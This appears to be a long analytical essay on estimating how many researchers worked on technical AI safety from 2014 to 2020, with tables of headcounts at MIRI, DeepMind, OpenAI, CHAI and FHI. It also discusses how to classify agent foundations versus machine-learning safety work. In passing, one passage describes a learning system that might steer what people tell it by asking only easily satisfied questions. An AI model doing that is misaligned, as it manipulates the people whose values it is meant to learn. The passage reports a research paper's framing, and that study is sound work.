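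Another commenter asked how much less useful research is when the researcher has never heard of the risk. He thought the loss might be only 10 percent, but he would not have been very surprised if it were 98 percent. In the example above, the 405 people would be equivalent to about 365 with a 10 percent loss, or about 8 with a 98 percent loss.

Leech later said of his essay that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and that the model would be far more useful if someone could replace the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem. That seems right for judging neglectedness. The discount doesn't matter for a census by agenda, because a researcher who is 80 percent less effective still counts as one researcher, and the total depends only on who belongs on the list.

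### How the academic estimate entered a published total

Hilton made three estimates of the number of FTEs in technical AI safety, all meant to follow the same rules.

| Starting point | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Watch database | 196 | 76 to 536 |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 | 125 to 1,848 |
| McAleese's list, adapted | 267 | 110 to 552 |

Hilton adjusted the estimate based on Leech by changing the share of relevant computer science research to fit his own narrower definition and adding an allowance for academics outside computer science. The result was still almost three times the estimate from AI Watch. He then took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which is about 312 for technical research. The same calculation for governance and strategy gives about 107, and the total rounds to his published 400.

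The academic model based on Leech raised the technical figure by about a third, from about 229, even under rules that exclude indirect work. Hilton considered his judgement calls highly subjective, but did not think that spending more than two days on the estimate would improve it enough to matter. He also warned readers not to interpret the increase from 300 to 400 as growth, because it came from a better method.

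### The same dispute in recent counts

Nguyen and Barnett (2026) applied a much narrower rule, counting only people who worked directly on aligning superintelligent AI. In June 2026 they claimed in the original title of *PSA*, a short LessWrong post, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had met someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI. They counted the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They left out people who test models for dangerous capabilities, study how misalignment arises, or design controls for systems that might be misaligned, because they thought such work helps only indirectly. They later called the original title "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to say that almost nobody was *directly*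 working on *superintelligent* alignment.

The replies show how much the two added words matter. One researcher counted people who work on supervising stronger models, on interpretability and on how training generalises, and estimated that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. Another did not see why the post included DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, but excluded similar work on current models. Someone asked why MIRI was missing.

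The rule in *PSA*, applied to 2016, would probably count only MIRI, Paul Christiano and a handful of others, making agent foundations clearly the largest agenda. It would exclude most of the research that followed the 2016 list of concrete problems, because that research dealt with the AI systems of the time. The broader rule in the reply includes that research.

Plaut argued in 2025 that a table of safety organisations undercounts the field because it covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. He considered that number useful to know but much smaller than the field. He acknowledged that the table also overcounts, since some employees of these organisations do other things, but he expected the undercount to be larger. He had seen the undercount first-hand in academia, and he noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The table's author agreed, and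 gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on new alignment methods but is not counted in it.

The table's total was about 1,100 people, including those in policy and advocacy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats Plaut's point about organisations that use the label. It estimates that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI, but that figure covers risks besides power-seeking AI, so people missing from the table account for only part of the difference.

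Counts of papers differ by much more. A project published in 2026 used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. It classified 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019 and 26 of 3,669 from 2020 as AI safety, and put papers on fairness and explainability in other categories. By contrast, *The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, gives about 30,000 safety-related articles for 2017 to 2022. Its prominent clusters include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from.

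Most of this gap comes from where the two projects looked. The conference project found 114 safety papers between 2019 and 2022, or 0.7 percent of accepted papers. ETO put safety at about 2 percent of AI research, which implies a pool of around 1.5 million articles. ETO's broader definition may account for a factor of about three, and its larger pool for a factor of nearly a hundred. The comparison is rough because the years differ and conference papers are not typical of the whole literature.

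Neither project is much use for measuring agent foundations. The conference project placed only 27 of its 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, about 1 percent, in that category. It covers machine-learning conferences and misses workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Even so, four of the nine safety papers from 2019 had no link to any safety organisation or funder that the project tracked. This sample is tiny, but it suggests that lists of organisations were already missing some ML-based safety research before 2021.

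## Counting each organisation

Counting researchers by employer avoids much of the guesswork in the published totals, provided that employers disclose how many researchers they have. MIRI did so in most years from 2014 to 2019, but the companies did not, and the academic centres did so rarely and in units that are hard to compare with MIRI's.

### The end of 2016

In the 2017 funding review *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Seb Farquhar estimated that MIRI had 7 research fellows at the end of 2016, which made it the largest technical group. He put Google DeepMind second, with 3 to 4 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and wrote that "OpenAI and GoogleBrain probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs".

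It is unclear from Farquhar's text whether that phrase means the two companies had 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs in total or 0.5 to 1.5 each. If he meant the total, the three companies had 3.5 to 5.5 FTEs between them. If he meant each, they had 4 to 7, and the top of that range equals the number of safety researchers at MIRI.

The DeepMind figure is based on what Farquhar called anecdotal hiring information, and the company had not confirmed it. It is consistent with the names that became public. Business Insider reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had joined DeepMind's safety group, and that Jan Leike had also joined the company. Krakovna wrote on Twitter that two people had joined with her, presumably including Leike. Three arrivals would allow for about one more FTE among people already at the company, such as Laurent Orseau, who had worked on ways to interrupt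 a learning system safely.

MIRI's 7 is the most reliable of the three numbers. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reported "seven research fellows and assistant fellows" that March. One was Ryan Carey, who had joined in September 2016 as an assistant research fellow, which MIRI (2016) described as a junior post lasting one or two years. The 7 is a headcount, while Farquhar's company figures are FTEs. The difference is small because MIRI's staff logged an average of 40 to 50 hours a week, though Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the seven, planned to split his time between research and writing for a wider audience.

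### Spending and people

Farquhar mainly estimated the field's spending, which he put at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a very loose forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. These totals cover strategy, outreach and rationality training as well as technical research, at any organisation that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes with that aim.

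MIRI's part of the total is easy to check. Farquhar gave its 2016 budget as $1.75 million, and MIRI (2017) reported spending $1.73 million. The companies published no similar figures, so he used his rough figure of $300,000 per researcher for them, including overheads and computing.

That is why a move to a company raises estimated spending without adding a researcher. If someone who costs a non-profit $30,000 a year moves to OpenAI, the total rises by $270,000. If the non-profit then hires a replacement at the old salary, the field has gained one researcher and spending is $300,000 higher than at the start, but only $30,000 of that increase comes from the new researcher.

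The jump would be smaller than tenfold for a MIRI fellow. MIRI spent about $247,000 per fellow in 2016, not far below the assumed cost of an industry researcher. But part of that money paid for offices, workshops and administrators, which MIRI would have kept paying for after a fellow left.

### MIRI from 2014 to 2020

MIRI started 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, according to its *2014 review* (2015). Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined that April, so it ended the year with three. In 2015 it hired Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, while Soares moved out of research to run the organisation. That brought the total to six, the number given in MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016).

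The narrowest count for that year is six, counting only the fellows. MIRI had also begun paying its research associates, who worked at other institutions and spent "significant amounts of time" on MIRI's projects. Garrabrant became a fellow, and the other six associates included Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. MIRI also took on three research interns in 2015. Adding the associates and interns brings the total to 15, but MIRI did not say how many hours they worked.

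Hiring announcements were less reliable than the annual reviews. MIRI's *September 2015 newsletter* (2015) announced that Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász would join as full-time researchers later that year. Garrabrant arrived in December. Bárász had signed on but not started by October 2016, and he is not among the five people MIRI named as its research hires for 2017. Growth targets were also optimistic. In mid-2015, MIRI set a goal of about ten researchers. In March 2017, it had seven and expected to reach ten within three or four months.

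MIRI seems to have published no total for the end of 2017, but a later figure allows an estimate. MIRI (2019) announced in December 2019 that it was "up eight research staff" over two years and that a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the team to 20. Subtracting nine from 20 leaves 11 at the end of 2017. If the eight were new hires, without subtracting people who had left, the 2017 total was higher.

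The 11 is hard to reconcile exactly with the 7 of a year earlier. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) named five new research staff and reported that the researchers on its machine-learning agenda had left. Seven plus five, minus at least two departures, gives at most ten. MIRI may have hired someone it did not name, since it introduced its list with the word "including". It may also have started counting Soares again, since by 2020 it was describing him as a senior researcher as well as executive director. The category had also widened from research fellows to "research staff", and the new staff included software engineers.

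MIRI announced in the summer of 2018 that two more full-time research staff had joined, bringing its total to about 13. The September 2018 spreadsheet, which left MIRI out, listed 37 people with a safety focus, so the combined count is about 50. A third person had joined MIRI by the end of the year, bringing its total to about 14. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) names the three as Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and the programmer Edward Kmett.

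MIRI also had nine research interns in 2018, who stayed for two and a half months on average. Including them would raise that year's research headcount from 14 to 23 but add less than two FTE.

The December 2019 announcement implies 19 research staff, including one on a six-month trial. MIRI did not say how many of the 19 were engineers. Its research staff had nearly tripled since the end of 2016, but its spending had grown about three and a half times, to around $6 million. Dividing that spending by the 2016 cost per fellow gives 24 researchers, five more than the announcement implies. Budgets are therefore a poor way to estimate headcount, even within one organisation.

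The record of MIRI's headcount ends in 2020. In December, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its leaders had lost hope in the main line of work they had pursued since 2017 and that some of the staff on it were leaving, but it gave no headcount. The total was probably below 20 by the end of the year, unless new recruits had replaced the people who left. A year earlier, MIRI had been planning to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. Spending is not a reliable indicator of headcount for 2020, because it rose to slightly above $7.4 million partly to pay for moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

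### CHAI

CHAI, the Berkeley centre, had hardly begun to recruit by the end of 2016. The Future of Life Institute reported that when CHAI opened that August, it was still hoping to find doctoral students and postdocs. Its research capacity that year was therefore the time that Stuart Russell, his colleagues and their existing students could spare.

The only figure for 2018 is an estimate of 8 to 11 FTEs from the LessWrong discussion, an insider's "quick mental count" of the Berkeley branch. A December headcount would overstate the year's FTEs because students arrived in August. Five people starting in the middle of that month would add five to the headcount but fewer than two FTEs to the year. CHAI sent four graduate students and two interns to the NeurIPS conference that December. This is consistent with the estimate but only weak evidence for it, since not everyone at the centre would be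 expected to attend.

*2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them doctoral students), 5 staff, and many undergraduates and interns. The investigators, graduate students and postdocs add up to about 39, close to the 41 that Gavin Leech counted in the same year.

CHAI appears to have quadrupled in two years only because the two counts measure different things. The 2020 list is a headcount that includes the centre's branches at Michigan and Cornell, while the earlier estimate is in FTE and covers Berkeley alone. CHAI's spending rose by about half, from $1.45 million in 2018 to a planned $2.15 million in 2020, which is probably closer to its real growth. If the Berkeley branch grew at that rate, it had between 12 and 16 FTEs by 2020. This assumes that the cost per researcher held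 steady, which was not true of MIRI.

### The companies after 2016

DeepMind did not publish the size of its technical safety team or a list of its members between 2017 and 2020. In 2017 it opened a separate ethics unit to study the effects of AI on society. *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics research group*, in International Business Times UK, reported that the company expected the unit to grow to 25 people within a year. Counting those 25 people as technical safety researchers would give DeepMind at least six times as many as Farquhar counted.

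Even team members find it hard to say who counts as part of a safety team. When a forum user asked in 2024 how big DeepMind's alignment and frontier safety teams were, a staff member replied that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible. The teams had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024, so they had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. DeepMind's safety team in 2020 was probably no larger, unless it shrank in between.

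For OpenAI, only names are available, not totals. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) identified Amodei and Paul Christiano as colleagues on safety work, so the company had at least two safety researchers by July 2017. Two full-time researchers would exceed Farquhar's range for December 2016, but the team was hiring and could have grown by July.

Author lists provide more names, but they do not show how people spent their time. Six researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. One of them was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who also helped run the company. Author lists also leave out engineers and new recruits who had not yet published. A count of authors could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without a membership list.

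### FHI, Ought and smaller employers

No separate count of the small technical group at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) seems to exist for any year from 2014 to 2020. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* lists Armstrong as a research fellow and Leike as a research associate. Armstrong was still there in 2020, when MIRI also listed him as a research associate, but Leike had moved to DeepMind by then. Owain Evans, also at Oxford, had a grant to study how a system could learn people's preferences from their often irrational choices. FHI therefore had at least two technical staff in 2016, and probably not many more.

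Ought is a San Francisco non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller started in 2018. It looked for ways to break hard-to-check tasks into parts that are easy to check, so that people could supervise capable AI systems. It has no known staff count before 2021. Its experiments recruited participants to answer questions, and they should not count as researchers.

Other small employers raise the total slightly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale, hired six people for its research team in 2020, according to a member's post in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding*. Four were full-time research staff, one was a research engineer and one was a part-time assistant. Some of the group's research concerned strategy, so not all six were technical researchers.

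### The grant recipients of 2015

The largest omission from the 2016 figures is academics with grants from the Future of Life Institute. According to *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Most were due to start by September 2015. Farquhar assumed that universities would be slow to release the money, so he put none of the spending in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, the grants paid for about $2.6 million of work in 2016, well above MIRI's whole budget.

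Not all the teams did technical research. The grants included a study of AI's economic effects by Michael Webb of Stanford and a project by Heather Roff on keeping AI-driven weapons under human control. As a rough guide to the proportions, seven of the first ten project summaries in alphabetical order are technical, such as Thomas Dietterich's plan for systems that notice when they face a situation nobody anticipated. The other three are about legal liability, the steps people might take to build superintelligence, and which safety research to fund first.

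The 37 grants also include $1.5 million for a strategy centre under Nick Bostrom and, it seems, four grants for conferences and education totalling about $450,000. That leaves 32 research projects and around $5 million, or roughly $160,000 each. Over three years, a typical project received a little over $50,000 a year, a sixth of what Farquhar assumed for one industry researcher. That would pay for part of a doctoral student or postdoc, and perhaps some of a professor's summer salary.

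If seven in ten of the 32 projects were technical, there were about 22 technical teams. They would add 5 or 6 FTEs to the field at a quarter of an FTE each, or 22 at one FTE each. The gap between those estimates is more than twice the size of the largest known group at the time, MIRI, which had 7 researchers. The institute that gave the grants described what each team would study, but counting researchers also requires knowing how many people were on each team, how much of their time went to the project, and whether they would have done the same work without the grant.

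Some recipients already appeared on other lists. MIRI administered three of the grants: $250,000 over three years for its own technical agenda, $49,310 for the forecasting project AI Impacts, and $36,750 for Ramana Kumar, one of its research associates. Christiano received a grant in his own name.

### The figures by organisation and year

The table gives the best available number for each employer. MIRI has a usable figure for every year except 2020, but DeepMind and OpenAI have none after 2017, so any hiring they did from 2018 to 2020 is missing.

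| Organisation | Date | Number | Unit | Source and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | start of 2014 | 1 | full-time technical researchers | MIRI; good |
| MIRI | end of 2014 | 3 | research team | MIRI, with names; good |
| MIRI | end of 2015 | 6 | research team | MIRI, with names; good |
| MIRI | end of 2016 | 7 | research fellows, including an assistant | MIRI and Farquhar agree; good |
| MIRI | end of 2017 | about 11 | research staff, including engineers | subtraction from the total in MIRI; fair |
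| MIRI | end of 2018 | about 14 | research staff, including engineers | the 2017 figure plus three hires in MIRI; fair |
| MIRI | December 2019 | 19 | research staff, one on trial | MIRI; good |
| MIRI | end of 2020 | unknown | | MIRI reported departures without a total |
| DeepMind | end of 2016 | 3–4 | FTE | Farquhar, from anecdotal information; weak |
| DeepMind | 2017–2020 | unknown | | |
| OpenAI and Google Brain | end of 2016 | 0.5–1.5, jointly or each | FTE | Farquhar; weak |
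| OpenAI | July 2017 | at least 2 | named people | 80,000 Hours; a minimum |
| OpenAI | 2018–2020 | unknown | | |
| CHAI | end of 2016 | unknown | | still recruiting |
| CHAI, Berkeley only | 2018 | 8–11 | FTE | an insider's mental count; fair |
| CHAI, three campuses | September 2020 | about 39 | faculty investigators, students and postdocs | Russell; good, but a headcount |
| FHI, technical staff | 2016 | at least 2 | named people | a minimum |
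| FHI, technical staff | other years | unknown | | |
| Ought | 2018–2020 | unknown | | |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2020 | 6 | people hired that year, not all technical | a staff member's forum post; fair |
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | 37 | teams, not all technical | Future of Life Institute; good for teams, nothing on people's time |

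## Assigning researchers to agent foundations or machine-learning safety

A list of researchers by organisation doesn't show what each person worked on. Someone estimating the numbers can classify researchers by employer, stated agenda, or publications. The choice hardly affects the counts for OpenAI or Google Brain, whose safety researchers worked on machine learning (ML) under any of these methods, but it matters a great deal for MIRI, which was the largest group at the end of 2016 and employed most of the people who worked on agent foundations.

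### Employer, stated agenda and published output

The quickest method is to sort researchers by employer, counting everyone at MIRI under agent foundations and everyone at OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI under ML-based safety. This requires only the size of each organisation. It tends to overstate the size of agent foundations, because some MIRI staff worked on other things, while the companies apparently had very few people working on agent foundations.

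Sorting by stated agenda relies on research proposals, hiring announcements and annual plans. Someone counting researchers can use these to divide an organisation, or even one person's time, between agent foundations and machine-learning safety. However, people announce plans when they are optimistic about them and seldom announce that they have dropped them, so this method makes MIRI's machine-learning side in 2016 look larger than it was.

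A count based on published output classifies researchers by the subject of their papers and posts. This captures work people actually did, but it misses engineers who are never listed as authors and anyone whose employer keeps results private. Papers can also come out long after the work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a 2019 paper in which Andrew Critch proved a result about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and the result was older still.

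### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In May 2016, MIRI announced that half its team would work on a new agenda about advanced ML systems (MIRI 2016). The three researchers, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Critch, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year and the rest on the older agenda. They wanted to know what would follow if techniques similar to the ML of the time succeeded in creating AGI.

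*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight problems. One is ambiguous training data. Suppose every training photograph with a tank was taken on a cloudy day, and every one without a tank on a sunny day. A system trained on them could have learned to recognise either tanks or weather. The goal is a general way for the system to detect that a tank in sunshine is a doubtful case and ask a person. Another problem is avoiding unusual examples. A system trained on 100 burritos should be able to make more without producing a tiny one that is cheap and still technically a burrito.

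These problems are about ML systems, so they count as ML-based safety by subject. The work was closer to agent foundations in method, because the researchers mostly looked for definitions and proofs and did not train models. Defining ML-based safety as experimental work would exclude all three researchers.

The announced plan also gave the new agenda less than half of MIRI's research time. If "the bulk" of three researchers' time meant three quarters, the agenda would have received 2.25 full-time equivalents (FTEs) from a team of six, or about 38 percent. In July, MIRI rounded this up to "about half of our time".

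Even that was optimistic, because Taylor, who led the agenda, wrote about a year later that they had mostly worked on other things while officially in charge of it. In the autumn of 2016 Taylor worked on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical sentences and one of the main results in agent foundations. Taylor then spent time on why Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about alignment, and later on strategy. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists Taylor, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat as studying how an idealised method of prediction could produce "misaligned subagents". MIRI considered this work closest to a topic on its agent foundations agenda.

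Taylor gave several reasons for the slow progress. The group had chosen the problems because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition about how to solve them. With logical induction, by contrast, researchers could picture what a solution would look like before they found one. It was unclear whether some of the ML problems, such as giving a system goals about the world instead of its own sensory readings, could be stated mathematically. Taylor also preferred theory to experiment, and theory alone made little progress on these problems. Work on ambiguous data, with help from Ryan Carey, had come to look like a dead end.

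MIRI's published progress scores fit this account. Nate Soares rated progress in each research area for 2016 from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Logical uncertainty, grouped with a related topic, scored 5. MIRI put most of its ML work under error tolerance, which scored 1, and value specification, which scored 2. A low score can result from hard problems as well as few hours of work, so the scores alone do not show how much time people spent.

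If all three researchers gave the agenda a quarter of their time, as Taylor may have done, it received about 0.75 FTE. If LaVictoire and Critch kept to the plan, it received about 1.75 FTE. There seems to be no record of how the two divided their time.

MIRI did not rebuild its ML team. In October 2016 its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, hoped that after two agent foundations researchers, the next few hires would work on ML. The researchers on the ML agenda moved on to other projects in 2017, and three of the people MIRI hired that year, Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, worked on agent foundations.

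### Leech's claim and Bensinger's correction

MIRI's announced split between agent foundations and ML was still being cited long after the ML work had ended. Gavin Leech wrote in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its ML agenda. He supposed that MIRI wanted to cover the possibility of prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built by scaling up existing techniques. Applying his claim to MIRI's team of 19 at the end of 2019 would move nine or ten people from agent foundations to ML.

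A commenter replied that, as far as they knew, MIRI had never done much work on the agenda because the key researchers left, but warned that this was third-hand. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, confirmed the account. He said that MIRI's researchers still looked at the problems from time to time but mostly did not find them tractable enough to focus on. Leech added a note to his essay and admitted that he should have paid more attention to his confusion when he read the old announcement.

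Bensinger also objected to the link with prosaic alignment. A researcher can believe that AGI may descend from current ML techniques, or that working with ML concepts improves our understanding of alignment, without believing that anyone can align such a system using existing ideas. He thought MIRI's ML agenda was based on some combination of the first two beliefs, and that its researchers expected to need deep new insights into intelligence. As far as he knew, none of MIRI's major research programmes had focused on prosaic alignment.

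Under his distinction, the three researchers of 2016 belong under ML-based safety, at least for the hours they spent on the agenda, but none of them belongs under prosaic alignment.

The line is harder to draw from the agenda's assumptions about technology. A comment on Soares's Effective Altruism Forum post *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016) described the agenda as a response to a pessimistic scenario in which AGI arrives soon and its methods are not much more principled than modern deep learning. Prosaic alignment researchers had a similar future in mind. Bensinger's point concerns what people thought it would take to make such a system safe, which a counter cannot learn from an agenda's title.

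### MIRI's undisclosed research

In 2017 MIRI began another set of projects and kept the results private. At first it said it wanted software engineers for this work to test "AI safety ideas related to machine learning", so anyone counting researchers by stated agenda that year would have put those engineers under ML safety.

Soares (2018) described the work quite differently, as MIRI's search for new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in many small steps. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. Soares did not expect the resulting programs to classify images of cats any time soon. He called the work "quite contiguous" with MIRI's research in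 the style of agent foundations, and thought people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new projects either.

The new recruits' backgrounds fit this description. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) introduced Edward Kmett as a prominent Haskell developer and James Payor as a former software startup employee who had studied mathematics and computer science at MIT. Counting all programmers at safety organisations as ML safety researchers would have misclassified both.

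The safest choice is to put this research in a third category for undisclosed work, because neither of the usual labels fits it well. It was not ML-based safety, since it neither used nor studied ML systems in the ordinary sense. Calling it agent foundations follows Soares's description, but it stretches a term that usually means mathematical and philosophical work, and outsiders cannot check the description against results. If a count allows only the two usual labels, agent foundations is the better choice.

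The third category would be large. In 2020, MIRI called the undisclosed projects begun in 2017 its largest focus of the past few years, and warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole. It did not say how many people worked on the projects. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI cut back the undisclosed projects, while several researchers continued their public work on agent foundations.

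One member of the staff, Evan Hubinger, did neither. He spent much of 2020 on a survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he described as the leading prosaic alignment proposals. He also designed new versions of the debate method. Sorting researchers by employer would classify him as an agent foundations researcher, although his published work that year was mostly about training ML systems.

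### Researchers who fit neither label

Sorting by employer puts Christiano on the machine-learning side because he worked at OpenAI. Sorting by output also supports this because he worked on the 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences, but much of his work was theory, especially on amplification.

Amplification is a way to train an AI system on tasks too hard for a person to judge. A person splits a difficult question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a modestly capable assistant and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do better than the assistant alone. The researcher then trains a new assistant to produce the group's answers directly, which is much faster, and repeats the process with the new assistant. This works for hard problems only if people can break down difficult thinking in this way, which many researchers doubted.

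In the discussion under *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), Christiano compared his approach with MIRI's. He thought that both required breaking cognitive work into smaller steps, and that anyone who solved agent foundations would also have solved amplification, though not the reverse. He also expected MIRI's idealised reasoners to run into reliability problems like those of ML systems. However, he was already writing code for others to criticise, and he had coined the term prosaic alignment. According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he and MIRI's researchers also saw themselves as pursuing different directions. He fits better on the ML side, although in a count that contrasts theory with experiment he would belong mostly with MIRI.

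Stuart Armstrong of FHI is hard to classify for a different reason, since he was also a MIRI research associate. In 2016, MIRI announced *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Armstrong wrote with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau, as work on designing agents that tolerate errors. In 2020 he wrote a paper with Jan Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind on systems that learn what to value while they act. Such a system may influence what it learns. When it asks people what they want, for example, it might ask only the questions whose answers are easiest to satisfy. The paper gives conditions under which a system cannot do this. It is a mathematical paper about learning agents, with one author at a philosophy institute that also did technical work and three at an ML company.

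The rest of FHI's small technical group was mixed too. Owain Evans's research on learning people's preferences was closer to ML. FHI's researchers therefore need to be classified individually, and Armstrong should probably count as half a researcher in each category.

CHAI looks simpler to classify, since most of its researchers worked in a university computer science department and published in AI, but Dewey observed that its researchers and students had taken up problems that MIRI had proposed. These included value specification, or how to tell a system what to aim for, and corrigibility, or whether a system accepts correction from its operators. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, Soares was the primary author of a 2015 paper on corrigibility. In 2017, MIRI's Carey published an analysis of when a framework associated with CHAI fails to produce corrigibility.

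Both problems were on MIRI's list of research areas, alongside decision theory and logical uncertainty. If agent foundations meant everything on that list, it would include some of CHAI's students, which would surprise most people in the field, probably including the students themselves. The core of the agenda, highly reliable agent design, excludes both problems, so someone who counts by that narrower definition can leave CHAI under ML safety. The boundary moved again in 2017, when Garrabrant reorganised the agenda into four problems. MIRI put work on learning human values under one of them, robust delegation, which is about trusting a successor or a more capable system.

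The table shows how the three methods treat some of the hard cases.

| Researcher | By employer | By stated agenda | By published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor at MIRI, 2016 | agent foundations | ML | mostly agent foundations |
| A software engineer at MIRI, 2019 | agent foundations | undisclosed, closer to agent foundations | usually nothing to sort |
| Hubinger at MIRI, 2020 | agent foundations | ML, prosaic alignment | mostly ML |
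| Christiano at OpenAI, 2017 | ML | ML, prosaic alignment | experiments with ML, and theory |
| Armstrong, 2020 | FHI, with a post at MIRI | mixed | mathematics of learning agents |
| A CHAI student working on corrigibility | ML | value alignment | ML, on a problem from MIRI's list |

### Who publicly worked on agent foundations

A list of names compiled from MIRI's pages and papers is a useful check on any total. The list below covers people who publicly worked on the subject between 2016 and 2020, but not those who worked only on undisclosed projects.

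| Researcher | Connection with MIRI | Public work |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | staff | logical induction; embedded agency; Cartesian frames |
| Abram Demski | staff from 2017 | embedded agency; decision theory |
| Sam Eisenstat | staff from 2017 | logical uncertainty; decision theory |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | staff from 2017 | logical induction; stable decision-making |
| Nate Soares | executive director | logical induction; functional decision theory |
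| Eliezer Yudkowsky | staff | functional decision theory |
| Benya Fallenstein | staff | logical uncertainty; systems that reason about themselves |
| Jessica Taylor | staff until 2017 | logical induction; problems with idealised prediction |
| Andrew Critch | on the staff in 2016 | cooperation between programs |
| Vanessa Kosoy | research associate | learning theory; infra-Bayesianism |
| Alex Appel | co-author with Kosoy | infra-Bayesianism |

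Embedded agency, the subject of a long introduction by Demski and Garrabrant, is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe situations in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on where an observer draws it. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for an agent whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in someone else's prediction of the agent.

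The 11 people did not all work on agent foundations at the same time. In 2016 the active group was probably eight people: Garrabrant, Taylor, Critch, Soares, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Kosoy and Benson-Tilsen, who helped with logical induction before joining MIRI. By 2020 it was Garrabrant, Demski, Kosoy and Appel, and probably Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen, which makes six. Soares and Yudkowsky had turned mainly to the undisclosed work, which Fallenstein had helped to start. The public part of agent foundations therefore did not grow while MIRI's research staff nearly tripled.

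The list may omit a few people. MIRI presents its team page as incomplete, and several of the biographies seem to date from when people were hired. Garrabrant's biography, for example, lists logical uncertainty as his main area and omits his later work. Other people are borderline cases, including Armstrong, Carey and Wei Dai, an independent thinker who wrote about decision theory. MIRI also paid basic expenses for outside groups through its MIRIx programme, and some of their members may have worked on these problems in their spare time.

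The associates also complicate a count in FTEs, because some may not have worked full-time on safety. MIRI lists Kosoy, for example, as an algorithm engineer at another company.

### How few others joined

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, observed that MIRI's researchers had proposed the agenda and remained the main people pursuing it. Parts of it overlapped with active fields, but researchers in those fields mostly asked other questions. For example, academic philosophers studying decision theory mostly compared two established theories, while researchers on MIRI's agenda worked almost entirely on functional decision theory. No academic discipline had adopted the research or fully evaluated it.

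In 2017, Dewey looked for outside supporters of highly reliable agent design. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review papers on it, and its own technical advisers had also assessed the work. Some reviewers found individual results novel and impressive, but the agenda had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. Allowing for other approaches that might make it unnecessary, he put the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI at around 10 percent.

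He considered whether communication alone explained the lack of interest, since MIRI was outside the academic system and its researchers wrote differently from most academics. He believed it did in philosophy, where MIRI's decision theory had won few advocates although he thought it was very good work. He doubted that it explained the reaction in AI, because the reviewers had understood the papers well and AI researchers had readily taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, including value specification and corrigibility.

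Dewey described opinions about the research, not how many people did it. Still, professors rarely assign students to a subject they see little promise in, so it is unlikely that many academics were working on the agenda unnoticed. Dewey's funding advice also helps to explain why the agenda stayed small. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea, and was ambivalent about paying for it to expand.

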